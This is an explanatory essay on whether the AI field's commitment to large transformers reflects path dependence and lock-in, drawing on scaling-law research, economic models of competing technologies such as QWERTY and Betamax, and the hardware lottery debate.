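# Technical path dependence in AI and the commitment to large transformers trained at scale

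## What a commitment to large transformers consists of

Nearly all leading AI systems are large neural networks of one family, the transformer, trained with very large amounts of computation on chips built for that purpose. Technical path dependence is the idea that an outcome like this can depend partly on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. If that is so here, the field may also be locked in, meaning that the cost of switching deters each developer from leaving the dominant design, even if another might be better. Judging this requires knowing what the dominant design is, and "large transformers trained at scale" covers several things. The firms with the strongest closed models publish little about their architecture, so most public knowledge comes from research papers and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

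### How the systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Numbers go in, pass through layers of simple arithmetic, and come out as a prediction. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, describes training as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass the network computes a prediction for an example, and a loss function measures how far the prediction lies from the right answer. In the backward pass the training program works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. That list of slopes is the gradient, and the program uses it to move every parameter a small step downhill:

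new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, which is why van Duijn and colleagues call neural models largely black boxes. Older symbolic systems consisted of explicit, readable rules but handled the variety of real language poorly.

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In the textbook's example, a tokenizer keeps "beautiful" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Tokenizers use fragments because a vocabulary of whole words would be impractically large and would still miss new words, while single characters would make every text very long. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds information about the token's position.

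The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. As Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the core of a block is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens visible to it, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions. For all tokens together:

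Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. In a sentence about a swimmer on a river bank, attention lets the vector for "bank" pick up information from "river" and move away from the financial meaning. The feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately, with two matrix multiplications and a simple nonlinear step between them. Vaswani and colleagues built two stacks of six blocks for translation, one to process the source text and one to generate the translation. Most current language models use only the generating stack, made much deeper.

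The transformer's main rival in 2017 was the recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A text of n tokens therefore takes n steps that cannot run in parallel. An attention layer handles all positions in a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text. But it compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with n²·d, where d now stands for the length of a token's vector, while a recurrent layer's grows with n·d². Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention needed less computation when n was smaller than d, which was usually true of single sentences. It is often untrue of the long documents that people now feed to these models, and this has sustained interest in less demanding substitutes such as linear attention.

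Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token of a huge text collection from the tokens before it. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it. A mask blocks attention to later tokens, so a single pass over a passage yields a training signal at every position. Developers then refine the model on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues say this is attractive because judging an output is usually easier than writing a correct one from scratch. They describe reinforcement learning as the basis of current reasoning models.

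### Scaling laws and accelerators

How large should the model be, and how much text should it see? Developers answer with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training computation. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

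L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that remains at any scale. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the original fit described them poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The paper's own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the predicted loss for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens is about 1.97, which is 0.16 above the floor, E. Doubling both the model and the data takes roughly four times the computation and reduces that 0.16 to 0.12. The gains from scale are therefore predictable,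 but each one takes more computation than the last.

The formula also implies that the best way to divide a compute budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts were used. This is decent evidence that the rule holds for the models behind it, which are all transformers. Transformer developers therefore already have a forecast of what their money will buy, while developers of an untried architecture have to produce one first.

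This arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that carry out many operations in parallel. The most common are GPUs, originally designed for graphics. Attention and feed-forward layers consist mainly of large, regular matrix multiplications, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes much of the transformer's appeal to how well these suit GPU hardware and software. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats the move from recurrent networks to transformers and the move from ordinary processors to GPUs as parts of a single shift towards parallel computation.

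A model runs on a chip through kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on that particular chip. Existing kernels already mattered in 2017. The two common ways to score a query against a key were a small neural network and a plain dot product (multiply the entries pairwise and add), which in theory needed about the same amount of computation. Vaswani and colleagues used a scaled version of the dot product and noted that it ran much faster in practice because it could use highly optimised matrix-multiplication code.

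### Four commitments

AI's current direction involves at least four commitments: to neural networks trained by gradients, to scale as the main source of progress, to the transformer, and to the present training recipe of next-token pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Researchers have changed each of these without overturning the rest. The four are easy to treat as a single choice because, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), more powerful hardware, larger models, growing demand and expanding software have come to reinforce one another.

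Researchers can rely on scale without using gradient-trained networks, as they once did in machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed translation quality rising by a steady step with every doubling of the training text. The system's language model was an n-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences rather than with a neural network. By 2007 Google researchers had trained an n-gram model on 2 trillion tokens, comparable to the training data of modern language models. Such scaling drove machine translation for about a decade. Neural systems then swept the field's annual competitions within roughly two years, and in 2016 Google announced that Google Translate had switched to one. Researchers had replaced counting with gradient training but still relied on scale.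 The commitments are not completely independent, since a transformer is itself a neural network, and anyone who abandoned gradient-trained networks today would lose the transformer as well.

The original transformer is a good example of progress that came from better design rather than scale. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. On English-to-German translation it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with human translations. That was two points above the best earlier system, and the model needed less than a third of that system's training computation. The case for scale is an empirical claim about where progress usually comes from. Rich Sutton gave its best-known statement in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), where he argued that general methods that can use more computation win in the end. Researchers can reject that claim and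 still train transformers.

In the same 2017 paper, Vaswani and colleagues changed the architecture by removing recurrence, but they kept the existing method of training, using gradients and an existing optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) on standard translation datasets. The benefit of the new architecture depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, previously the leading type of recurrent network. The LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient in its use of computation at a lenient error target, and 29 times less efficient at a stricter one. The choice of optimiser, by contrast, made about the same difference at every scale. So architecture and scale are separate commitments that interact, and the more a developer relies on scale, the more efficiency it would lose by going back to an LSTM. These figures do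 not settle how newer alternatives would perform, including hybrid models that keep some full-attention layers and replace the rest.

Chinchilla is the clearest example of a change in the training recipe alone. Hoffmann and colleagues built it to test their formula, keeping the architecture and computing budget of an earlier model, Gopher, and changing only how the budget was divided between model size and data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on four times as much data. It beat Gopher across a large range of tests. The training recipe for BERT, a transformer from 2018, differed more. Its developers hid about 15% of the tokens and trained the model to fill the gaps from the context on both sides, whereas a GPT-style model predicts only the next token.

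Anyone making a claim about lock-in therefore needs to specify which commitment they mean. If every developer replaced attention next year with a layer that needs less compute, the commitment to the transformer would end, which would be fair evidence that architectures can change. But the new systems would still be neural networks trained by gradient descent, with internal rules that nobody wrote, so someone who hoped for designs that people can read might have gained nothing. Similarly, frequent changes to the training recipe are weak evidence that the field could give up neural networks, or even its reliance on scale.

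### Why the question is asked

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the worry behind it, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer while it is young, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in words that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Control can become difficult in more than one way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to constituencies that grow up around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. Another way is technical lock-in, where even people who agree that a change is needed may find that the equipment, software and know-how are all specific to the old design. Genus and Stirling connect Collingridge's idea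 of entrenchment with the economist Brian Arthur's work on lock-in. In AI, the concern is that developers and regulators may learn only from widespread use which systems they need to be able to interpret or verify, by which time designs that would have made this easier have fallen too far behind.

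## Path dependence and lock-in, with tests for each

The standard example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes found that the usual alphabetical layout made his machine's typing bars jam. As Arthur (1983) recounts in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Sholes rearranged the letters so that the bars for most words came up from different directions, and Remington's sewing-machine factory in New York made about 1,000 machines with the new layout, now known as QWERTY. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. The Dvorak keyboard, a rival layout that appeared in 1932, was reportedly 35% faster but never caught on.

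The economic historian Paul David made the story of the QWERTY keyboard famous in a 1985 article. He attributed QWERTY's survival to a coordination failure, in which nobody trains on Dvorak because Dvorak machines are hard to find, and the machines are hard to find because nobody trains on them. He also repeated a claim that typists who retrain recover the cost within ten days of starting. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the history does not show any harmful path dependence. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) pointed out that the story combines several claims of very different strength. Readers who agree that one thing led to another tend also to accept that the world is using the wrong keyboard, which is much harder to show.

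### Four ideas in one story

The QWERTY story combines path dependence and lock-in with two other ideas. Increasing returns means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Inefficiency means that people could have done better overall with an alternative they could feasibly have reached.

The four do not always occur together. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives an example of path dependence, in a loose sense, without increasing returns. Someone draws nineteen balls at random from an urn of ten maroon and ten brown, discards them, and from then on keeps drawing the last ball and putting it back. The first nineteen draws fix the colour of every later one. This is path dependence only in a loose sense because the final colour depends just on how many balls of each colour were discarded, and Page's strict definition requires that the order can matter too. Each maroon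 ball discarded makes maroon less likely on the next draw, which is the opposite of increasing returns. Page thinks that constraints of this kind, where one choice leaves less room for another, explain many cases that scholars attribute to increasing returns.

Increasing returns do not always produce lock-in either. Arthur noted that if the gains from experience run out, two technologies can keep sharing a market, because neither gets far enough ahead to win over the people who prefer the other. Increasing returns also do not guarantee path dependence. In another of Page's urns, drawing a colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, but the boost for brown is so much larger that the urn always ends up almost entirely brown.

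Lock-in can occur without inefficiency, as with the side of the road on which people drive. No driver can sensibly change sides alone, but if the two sides are equally good, nobody has lost anything. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) defines lock-in as the entry of a system into a region that it cannot leave without some outside shock. Under this definition, the system may get stuck in the best available state, one as good as any other, or one that everybody regrets.

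Page points out that history can influence each step of a process without influencing where the process ends. Where American settlers moved in 1852 depended on where others had moved in the three years before, but people would probably have settled the West by one route or another. Next year's AI models will likewise build on this year's, but that alone is poor evidence that the field would have ended up somewhere else if its early years had gone differently.

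### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The best-known account of how small events can decide such a contest is Arthur's model, first set out in the 1983 working paper and later published in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, and keep what they choose. Two kinds of adopter, R and S, exist in equal numbers and arrive in an order that an observer cannot predict. R-adopters naturally prefer A and S-adopters prefer B, but both kinds benefit from earlier adoptions of the technology they choose, because it improves with use.

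Suppose the payoffs are these:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-adopter | 10 + 0.2 × earlier adoptions of A | 6 + 0.2 × earlier adoptions of B |
| S-adopter | 6 + 0.2 × earlier adoptions of A | 10 + 0.2 × earlier adoptions of B |

At first every R-adopter picks A and every S-adopter picks B, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running tally of coin tosses. An S-adopter starts out 4 points worse off with A, and each unit of A's lead reduces that gap by 0.2 points. At a lead of 20, the two options are equal for an S-adopter, who we assume still picks B. Once the lead reaches 21, every later adopter of either type picks A, so the lead can only grow. If B gets 21 ahead, the R-adopters switch to B in the same way.

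The contest is therefore a random walk that stops at +21 or −21. Because each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down, the expected lead never changes. If A starts k adoptions ahead and wins with probability P, then

k = 21 × P − 21 × (1 − P), which gives P = (k + 21) / 42

From an even start, each option wins half the time. With a head start of 15, A wins with probability 36/42, or 6 in 7. The expected square of the lead rises by 1 with each arrival, and the square is always 21² = 441 when the contest ends. An even contest therefore takes 441 adoptions on average, and one that starts with A 15 ahead takes 21² − 15² = 216.

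This is path dependence in the strict sense, because the same events in a different order can produce a different outcome. For example, if 21 R-adopters come before 21 S-adopters, A gets 21 ahead and all 42 people adopt A. If the S-adopters come first, all 42 adopt B. If the two kinds alternate, the market splits evenly and neither technology is locked in.

The merits of the options still affect their odds of winning, although history decides how a particular contest goes. If S-adopters preferred B by only 2 points instead of 4, they would choose A once its lead exceeded 10. B would still need a lead of 21 to win over the R-adopters, so A's chance of winning from an even start would rise from 50% to 21/32, or about 66%.

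Arthur compared this with what happens when returns are constant or diminishing. If past adoptions make no difference, R-adopters always take A and S-adopters always take B. The lead still changes at random, but after 10,000 adoptions it is typically around 100, which gives the leader about 50.5% of the market. If each adoption instead lowers the payoff by 0.2, perhaps because the technology relies on some scarce input, R-adopters switch to B when A gets too far ahead, and the lead can never exceed 21. In both cases early luck has little effect on the final market shares, so an observer who knows people's preferences can predict them. With increasing returns, the same observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market but not which one.

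Lock-in also weakens ordinary policy. When A is 21 adopters ahead, a subsidy to B of slightly more than 0.2 would bring the next S-adopter back to B. When A is 121 ahead, the subsidy would have to be slightly more than 20.2. Arthur concluded that small taxes or subsidies can do nothing once the market has locked in, because the gap they have to close keeps widening.

Lock-in causes no overall loss in this example. A market that has gone entirely to A serves R-adopters better, and one that has gone entirely to B serves S-adopters better by the same amount. Either can beat a divided market, because everyone benefits from the improvements that come from using one technology. After 100 adoptions of A, even an S-adopter gets 26 from it. If the 100 adoptions had split evenly, the same person would get only 20 from B.

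To get an inefficient result, Arthur let the technologies improve at different speeds. In an example that Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, all adopters are alike, and the first gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B. B improves much faster and is the better technology once more than thirty people have adopted it. But the first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on, so nobody adopts B. Because the adopters are alike, their order of arrival doesn't matter, and the result is inefficient lock-in without path dependence.

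### When nobody knows which option is better

Arthur's adopters know exactly what each technology will give them on the day they choose, but developers of a new technology usually don't. Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, studied the choice among technologies of unknown merit, which mathematicians call a bandit problem. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In Cowan's model, as Liebowitz and Margolis describe it, each trial of a technology adds experience, which raises the payoff from later trials, and reduces the uncertainty about how good the technology is.

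Developers may abandon a better option because it had bad luck early on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everybody knows option A succeeds in half of all trials, but nobody knows that option B succeeds in 60%. A developer tries B and gives up as soon as its failures outnumber its successes by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If the developer waits until failures are ahead by five, the chance falls to 13%, and it stays above zero however large a lead the developer waits for. Once the developer drops B, no new evidence comes in to correct the mistake. People who overrate an option tend to discover their mistake eventually, because they keep using it.

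A central planner who cared about the long run would be more patient than individual adopters, who each bear the risk of a trial but share the benefit of what it reveals with others. Cowan found that central control raises the expected value of the whole process. One technology still comes to dominate, however, and it is not necessarily the best. Eventually, the planner can expect to lose more than it gains from another trial of the apparently worse option.

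A producer can become locked in to a technology even if no one else adopts it. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) models a single producer who gains expertise in a technology by using it and loses part of that expertise on switching to another. The gains from practice on any one technology eventually run out, so the producer has to keep switching to better ones to keep growing. An AI company with ten years of experience in training transformers could be locked in this way whatever its competitors do.

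Cowan's model seems closer than Arthur's to how research directions compete, since nobody knows the merits of an untried architecture. It also implies that when an alternative fails in a few early experiments, this is weaker evidence against it than it looks, especially if nobody has tried it since.

### Three degrees of path dependence

If lock-in can be harmless and some bad choices were reasonable when people made them, critics of a technology need to say exactly what went wrong. Liebowitz and Margolis proposed three degrees of path dependence for this purpose and illustrated them with two home video formats of the 1970s, Sony's Betamax and its rival VHS.

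In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. This would be the case if VHS and Betamax were equally good and the market settled on VHS by chance. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but people could not have known this when they made it. This would be the case if Betamax had later proved to have much more potential. In third-degree path dependence, the mistake is or was remediable, because enough information existed to identify a better option and there was a feasible way to reach it, but people did not take it. An example would be a market in which most buyers preferred Betamax but each wrongly believed that the others wanted VHS.

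Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only third-degree path dependence challenges standard economics, and that it is rare, mainly because a known and avoidable loss is also an opportunity for profit. Someone who sees that B is better can buy the rights to it cheaply, subsidise its first users, and recover the money from later ones, much as a landowner starting a business district offers low rents to the first tenants. For a remediable lock-in to last, somebody must know enough to make the right choice yet fail to profit from it, while adopters know little beyond their own payoffs. Arthur's model excludes these responses by assumption. Its adopters cannot wait, their payoffs do not depend on later adopters' choices, and nobody owns either technology.

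The real history of the video formats supports the critics. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which allowed longer recordings. The VHS machine that RCA began selling in 1977 could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. Within months VHS was ahead, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. So buyers abandoned an early leader for a product that suited them better, despite the benefits of compatibility. But the case may not be a severe test of lock-in. David notes that neither side had foreseen how important pre-recorded films and rental shops would become, so the benefits of compatibility may have been fairly small while Betamax was still ahead.

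David's main objection is that third-degree cases are rare by definition. If everyone could gain from a move even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have moved, so such cases are naturally "scarce as hens' teeth". He is interested in the larger set of cases in which switching is now too expensive. Suppose a better technology would be worth 80 to its users but switching would cost 100. Nobody should switch, so by this test nothing is wrong. Yet people are 80 worse off than they would have been with a different choice at the start, and that choice might have cost almost nothing. David's example is the year-2000 computer bug, which programmers might have avoided with trivial changes but was expensive to repair decades later.

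This objection is fair against anyone who asks only whether switching would be worthwhile today. It has less force against what Liebowitz and Margolis wrote, because their third degree also covers improvements that were feasible in the past. The dispute is then about what people knew, or could have found out, when they made the choice. David accepts that the pioneers of most of these technologies acted deliberately and for profit, but says they failed to imagine the larger systems that others would build around their work. Remington's engineers, for instance, did not foresee touch-typing. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme, such a result would usually be second-degree.

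David also asks who is supposed to supply the remedy. Private buyers and sellers may be unable to organise a switch that a government could bring about, so the absence of a private solution does not prove that none exists. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later restricted their negative verdict to private markets and said less is known about other settings.

The two sides also disagree about foresight. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if adopters can see that B will be better once enough people use it, and that enough people will, they will all choose B. Arthur concluded that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. Both outcomes are possible when each adopter's payoff depends on how many others eventually join. Everyone choosing B is then stable, and so is everyone choosing A, because nobody gains by switching alone. Knowing that B is better does not help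 unless people also expect others to choose it. A respected sponsor or a public commitment can create that expectation.

The critics have shown that increasing returns alone do not establish harmful lock-in, and that the famous examples are weaker than their popularity suggests. But they have not ruled it out, and their argument from profit works only where somebody can collect the gains from a better choice.

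### Three tests for AI

Claims about AI's commitment to large transformers need the same separation, which can be made by asking three questions about each of the four commitments in turn.

**Did early events decide the outcome?** The ideal evidence would be several independent histories. Liebowitz and Margolis thought it significant that VHS won separately in the United States, Europe and Japan, because an accident is unlikely to happen the same way three times. AI research is too interconnected to offer much evidence of this kind, so we have to ask whether plausible changes in timing, funding or equipment would have favoured another design. When the transformer appeared in 2017, recurrent networks were the established design, and the transformer overtook them much as VHS overtook Betamax. This counts against the simplest account of path dependence, in which the first option to get ahead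 stays ahead. But the transformer also suited existing chips and software, so earlier events may have given it an advantage before it appeared, which is the hardware lottery argument.

**Is leaving costly now?** The test is to compare what a developer would still have to spend or give up to switch with what it would gain. Popularity is not evidence of lock-in, because people also stay with an option when it is the best one. Nor is money already spent, which is gone whatever the developer does next. It also matters whether developers switch alone or together. If most of the cost comes from missing software and shared know-how, switching together could be cheap for each developer even though none would switch alone. A developer can face high switching costs even if the outcome was never in doubt, as in Arthur's example with one kind of adopter, so answering "no" to the question about early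 events does not settle this one.

**Is there a better option that could feasibly be reached?** This question is the hardest to answer, and speculating about what might have been is not enough. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss the claim that electric cars would have been better than petrol cars if engineers had spent the twentieth century improving batteries. They object that nobody can refute such a claim or find a real example of it, because it depends on knowledge that nobody ever acquired. The same objection applies to the claim that another architecture might have matched the transformer after ten years of equal investment. A stronger case would include results from the alternative at increasing scale, an estimate of the remaining cost, and evidence that a company or government could pay it.

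Whether an alternative is better also depends on the measure. If it produced output of the same quality for less money, developers would have a strong reason to adopt it, and the argument from profit suggests they would find it fairly quickly. If its advantage were that outsiders could interpret or verify it, much of the benefit would go to people who never pay the developer, and competition could keep developers from using the alternative even if everybody knew about it.

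## The hardware lottery argument

The argument comes from Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker, then at Google Brain, used the phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hardware and software make some ideas far cheaper to try than others.
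2. Most AI researchers cannot change the hardware, so they adapt their ideas to it. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million and the time at two to three years.
3. Ideas that suit the tools get good results early and attract more researchers, while ideas that don't suit them get poor results or none.
4. An idea's success is therefore weak evidence that it is the best one, and its failure is weak evidence that it is bad.

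Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a programmable computer. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered some of the design's ideas, such as conditional branching, about a century later, when they had components that could implement them.

### Hooker's cases from the history of AI

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the method for computing gradients, in 1963 and again in 1976 and 1988. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image. Yet deep networks were not widely accepted until about three decades after most of the algorithms existed. Hooker mainly blames the CPU for this delay. The CPU, the general-purpose processor in ordinary computers,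 handled instructions largely one at a time and was badly suited to large matrix multiplications. In the 2000s researchers solved this problem by adopting the GPU from computer graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Saphra and colleagues describe a similar delay in machine translation. In 1997, researchers proposed the encoder-decoder, in which one network encodes a sentence and another generates the translation. Others revived it in 2013, once GPUs had made large networks practical.

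These cases are good evidence that unsuitable tools can hold back a good idea for decades, because we know the idea eventually worked. Because it did, they are weaker evidence that tools can hold an idea back permanently. Researchers also had far larger datasets by 2012 than in 1989, so better chips were not the only change.

Hooker's second case is symbolic, rule-based AI. It dominated research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and its main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, handled logical expressions well. Researchers who wanted to build neural networks had no obviously suitable language until MATLAB in 1992. Hooker says even the specialised computers of the period, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, mostly favoured logic programming. She concludes that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because of its tools.

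That seems right, but symbolic AI had suitable tools for decades and still lost its leading position, so good tools were not enough to keep it there. Symbolic AI's popularity may also partly explain why the tools suited it, since engineers had good reason to build machines for the kind of AI that most researchers were already doing.

The most recent case is capsule networks, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2017 for recognising images. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents a part of an object together with properties such as its position and angle. Each capsule predicts what the whole object should look like, and routing by agreement gives more weight to predictions that match. Capsule networks were designed to handle rotation and the relation of parts to wholes better than convolutional networks do. AIwire's *AI's Cool New Thing* (2017) reported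 hopes that capsules would radically reduce the data and computation needed for training.

According to Hooker, the unusual operations in capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Missing software was part of the problem. In the Princeton project *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) used a tool that generates GPU code automatically to produce better kernels for some of these operations, and training became 2.2 times faster. So the first experiments understated how fast capsule networks could be. Capsule networks may still have been a worse idea, and their slow training shows only that testing them took a lot of computing time. Hooker takes no position on whether they are the future of computer vision.

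### Measuring the cost of unusual ideas

Hooker took the capsule example from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019), which explained how such a handicap arises. Programmers get good performance from accelerators by optimising large kernels for standard operations. Programming tools then encourage researchers to describe a model as a sequence of these operations. A researcher whose idea needs a different operation must write a new kernel or accept a slow program. Barham and Isard argued that linked assumptions run from the chip to the programming language, so researchers who depart from the mainstream at any point struggle to get acceptable speed. They complained that engineers kept improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. They explained how this could stop a good idea, but did not show how often it had.

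Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured part of the problem in *The Grand Illusion* (2023) by testing how well three popular software libraries, TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, worked on different chips. They tested about 65 functions from each library, made up of the 20 that programmers used most and a random sample ranging from common to rare. Wherever possible they used the library's own tests. They ran everything on a GPU (Nvidia's T4) and a TPU (Google's v3-8), and counted a function as failing if any of its tests did not run.

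| Library | Functions failing on GPU | Functions failing on TPU | Working functions slower on TPU than on GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both GPUs and TPUs, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, and 46% of PyTorch's top 20 functions failed on the TPU.

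A real project would probably slow down less than these tests suggest. The tests were very short, so delays from preparing code for the chip or moving data to it made up much of the total time, whereas a long training run spreads such delays over days. Mince and colleagues noted this difference. The tests also used software from 2022 and 2023, which engineers have since revised.

The results for JAX suggest that the portability of code depends partly on how much effort goes into the software that supports it. Google built JAX with the TPU's compiler in mind, yet nearly all the tested functions also ran on the GPU. But all the functions in the study already belonged to a major library. A researcher with a completely new operation has more work to do, and the study could not measure how many ideas researchers had dropped for that reason.

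### Whether the transformer's fit was luck

The transformer suited GPUs because its designers removed recurrence and chose an attention formula with that hardware in mind. Hooker compares hardware's influence on which ideas succeed to a lottery, but by 2017 the designers could already see which kinds of computation the hardware favored.

For anyone choosing a design that year, running well on available chips was an advantage. It counts as luck only if different chips could easily have existed and would have favoured something else. The industry could more plausibly have done without GPUs than without parallel chips of any kind. As Saphra and colleagues explain, manufacturers turned to parallel chips when shrinking transistors stopped bringing a matching fall in power use. They would have faced that problem even without demand for video games. A design that needs enormous amounts of computation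 would therefore probably have had to run in parallel on any practical chip.

The preference for large, regular matrix multiplications looks more like an accident. It may have excluded spiking networks, for example, whose neurons respond only when their inputs change and which can use much less energy. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) attributes the neglect of spiking networks largely to how hard they are to run on standard hardware.

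Fishman and Hancox-Li also give an example that hardware cannot explain. In a biological neuron, the branches that receive signals transform them in complicated ways before the cell adds them up. Artificial neurons usually just add weighted inputs and transform the total. Programmers could often copy the biological arrangement by changing a single line of code, but few have done so. Fishman and Hancox-Li think this is because the field values performance and has little interest in biological realism. If researchers also ignore ideas that are easy to run, then we can't conclude that an idea lost because of hardware just because it was hard to run.

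Chip makers also redesign their products to follow demand. In 2020 Hooker gave the example of pruning, in which developers remove individual parameters from a trained network. Existing chips could take little advantage of the resulting gaps, but manufacturers had begun selling new ones that could, and she expected more. This weakens the claim that hardware permanently fixes the direction of research. But a chip pays for itself only if people use it for several years, so companies prefer to design for models with known customers. An improvement to the dominant design is therefore likely to get suitable hardware long before an untested alternative does.

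After a design becomes dominant, engineers spend years adapting chips and kernels to it, so its good fit with today's hardware is partly a result of its success. Evidence about whether luck helped the design win has to come from the period before it became dominant.

### The Bitter Lesson as a rival explanation

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, has a different explanation for the success of general methods that can use more computation. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve performance. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, it becomes so abundant that methods that can use it outperform the others. Sutton therefore advised researchers to stop building in their own ideas about subjects such as space and objects, and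 to build only methods that can discover such structure. On this view, the transformer became dominant because it assumes little about its data and keeps improving with scale.

Hooker and Sutton both expect successful methods to make heavy use of existing hardware, so the transformer's success doesn't show which of them is right. They differ in how they think about computation. Sutton treats it as a single resource that becomes cheaper, while Hooker's argument implies that it becomes cheaper for some operations than for others. If so, a claim that a method "scales well" is partly a claim about the chips on which people tried to scale it.

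Sutton's chess example shows how easily the two accounts overlap. A computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, which also outperformed programs built on human understanding of the game. Sutton notes that this search used "special hardware and software". Hooker discusses chess too, as an exception to the rule that specialised machines found no funding, because the prestige of beating a human champion attracted corporate sponsors who paid for hardware suited to search.

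The two accounts may also explain different things, with hardware affecting when a method wins and generality affecting which method eventually wins. The cat experiment fits this reading, since the task was possible on CPUs, though very expensive, and cheaper CPUs might have brought deep learning to the same point some years later. A hardware lottery of this sort causes delay, but it would produce lasting path dependence only if it also stopped the losing methods from catching up.

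Some kinds of evidence could separate the explanations:

- **Comparisons by computation.** If a design reaches the same error with less arithmetic, its lead cannot come only from faster chips. The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM points towards merit, although researchers have also had years to tune transformers.
- **Better tools for a losing idea.** Engineers could write good kernels for a rejected design and train it at several sizes. If it caught up, that would support Hooker. If it stayed behind, its defeat probably had little to do with tools. Nair and Jiang improved the tools for capsule networks, but a faster program does not tell us how accurate a large capsule network would be.
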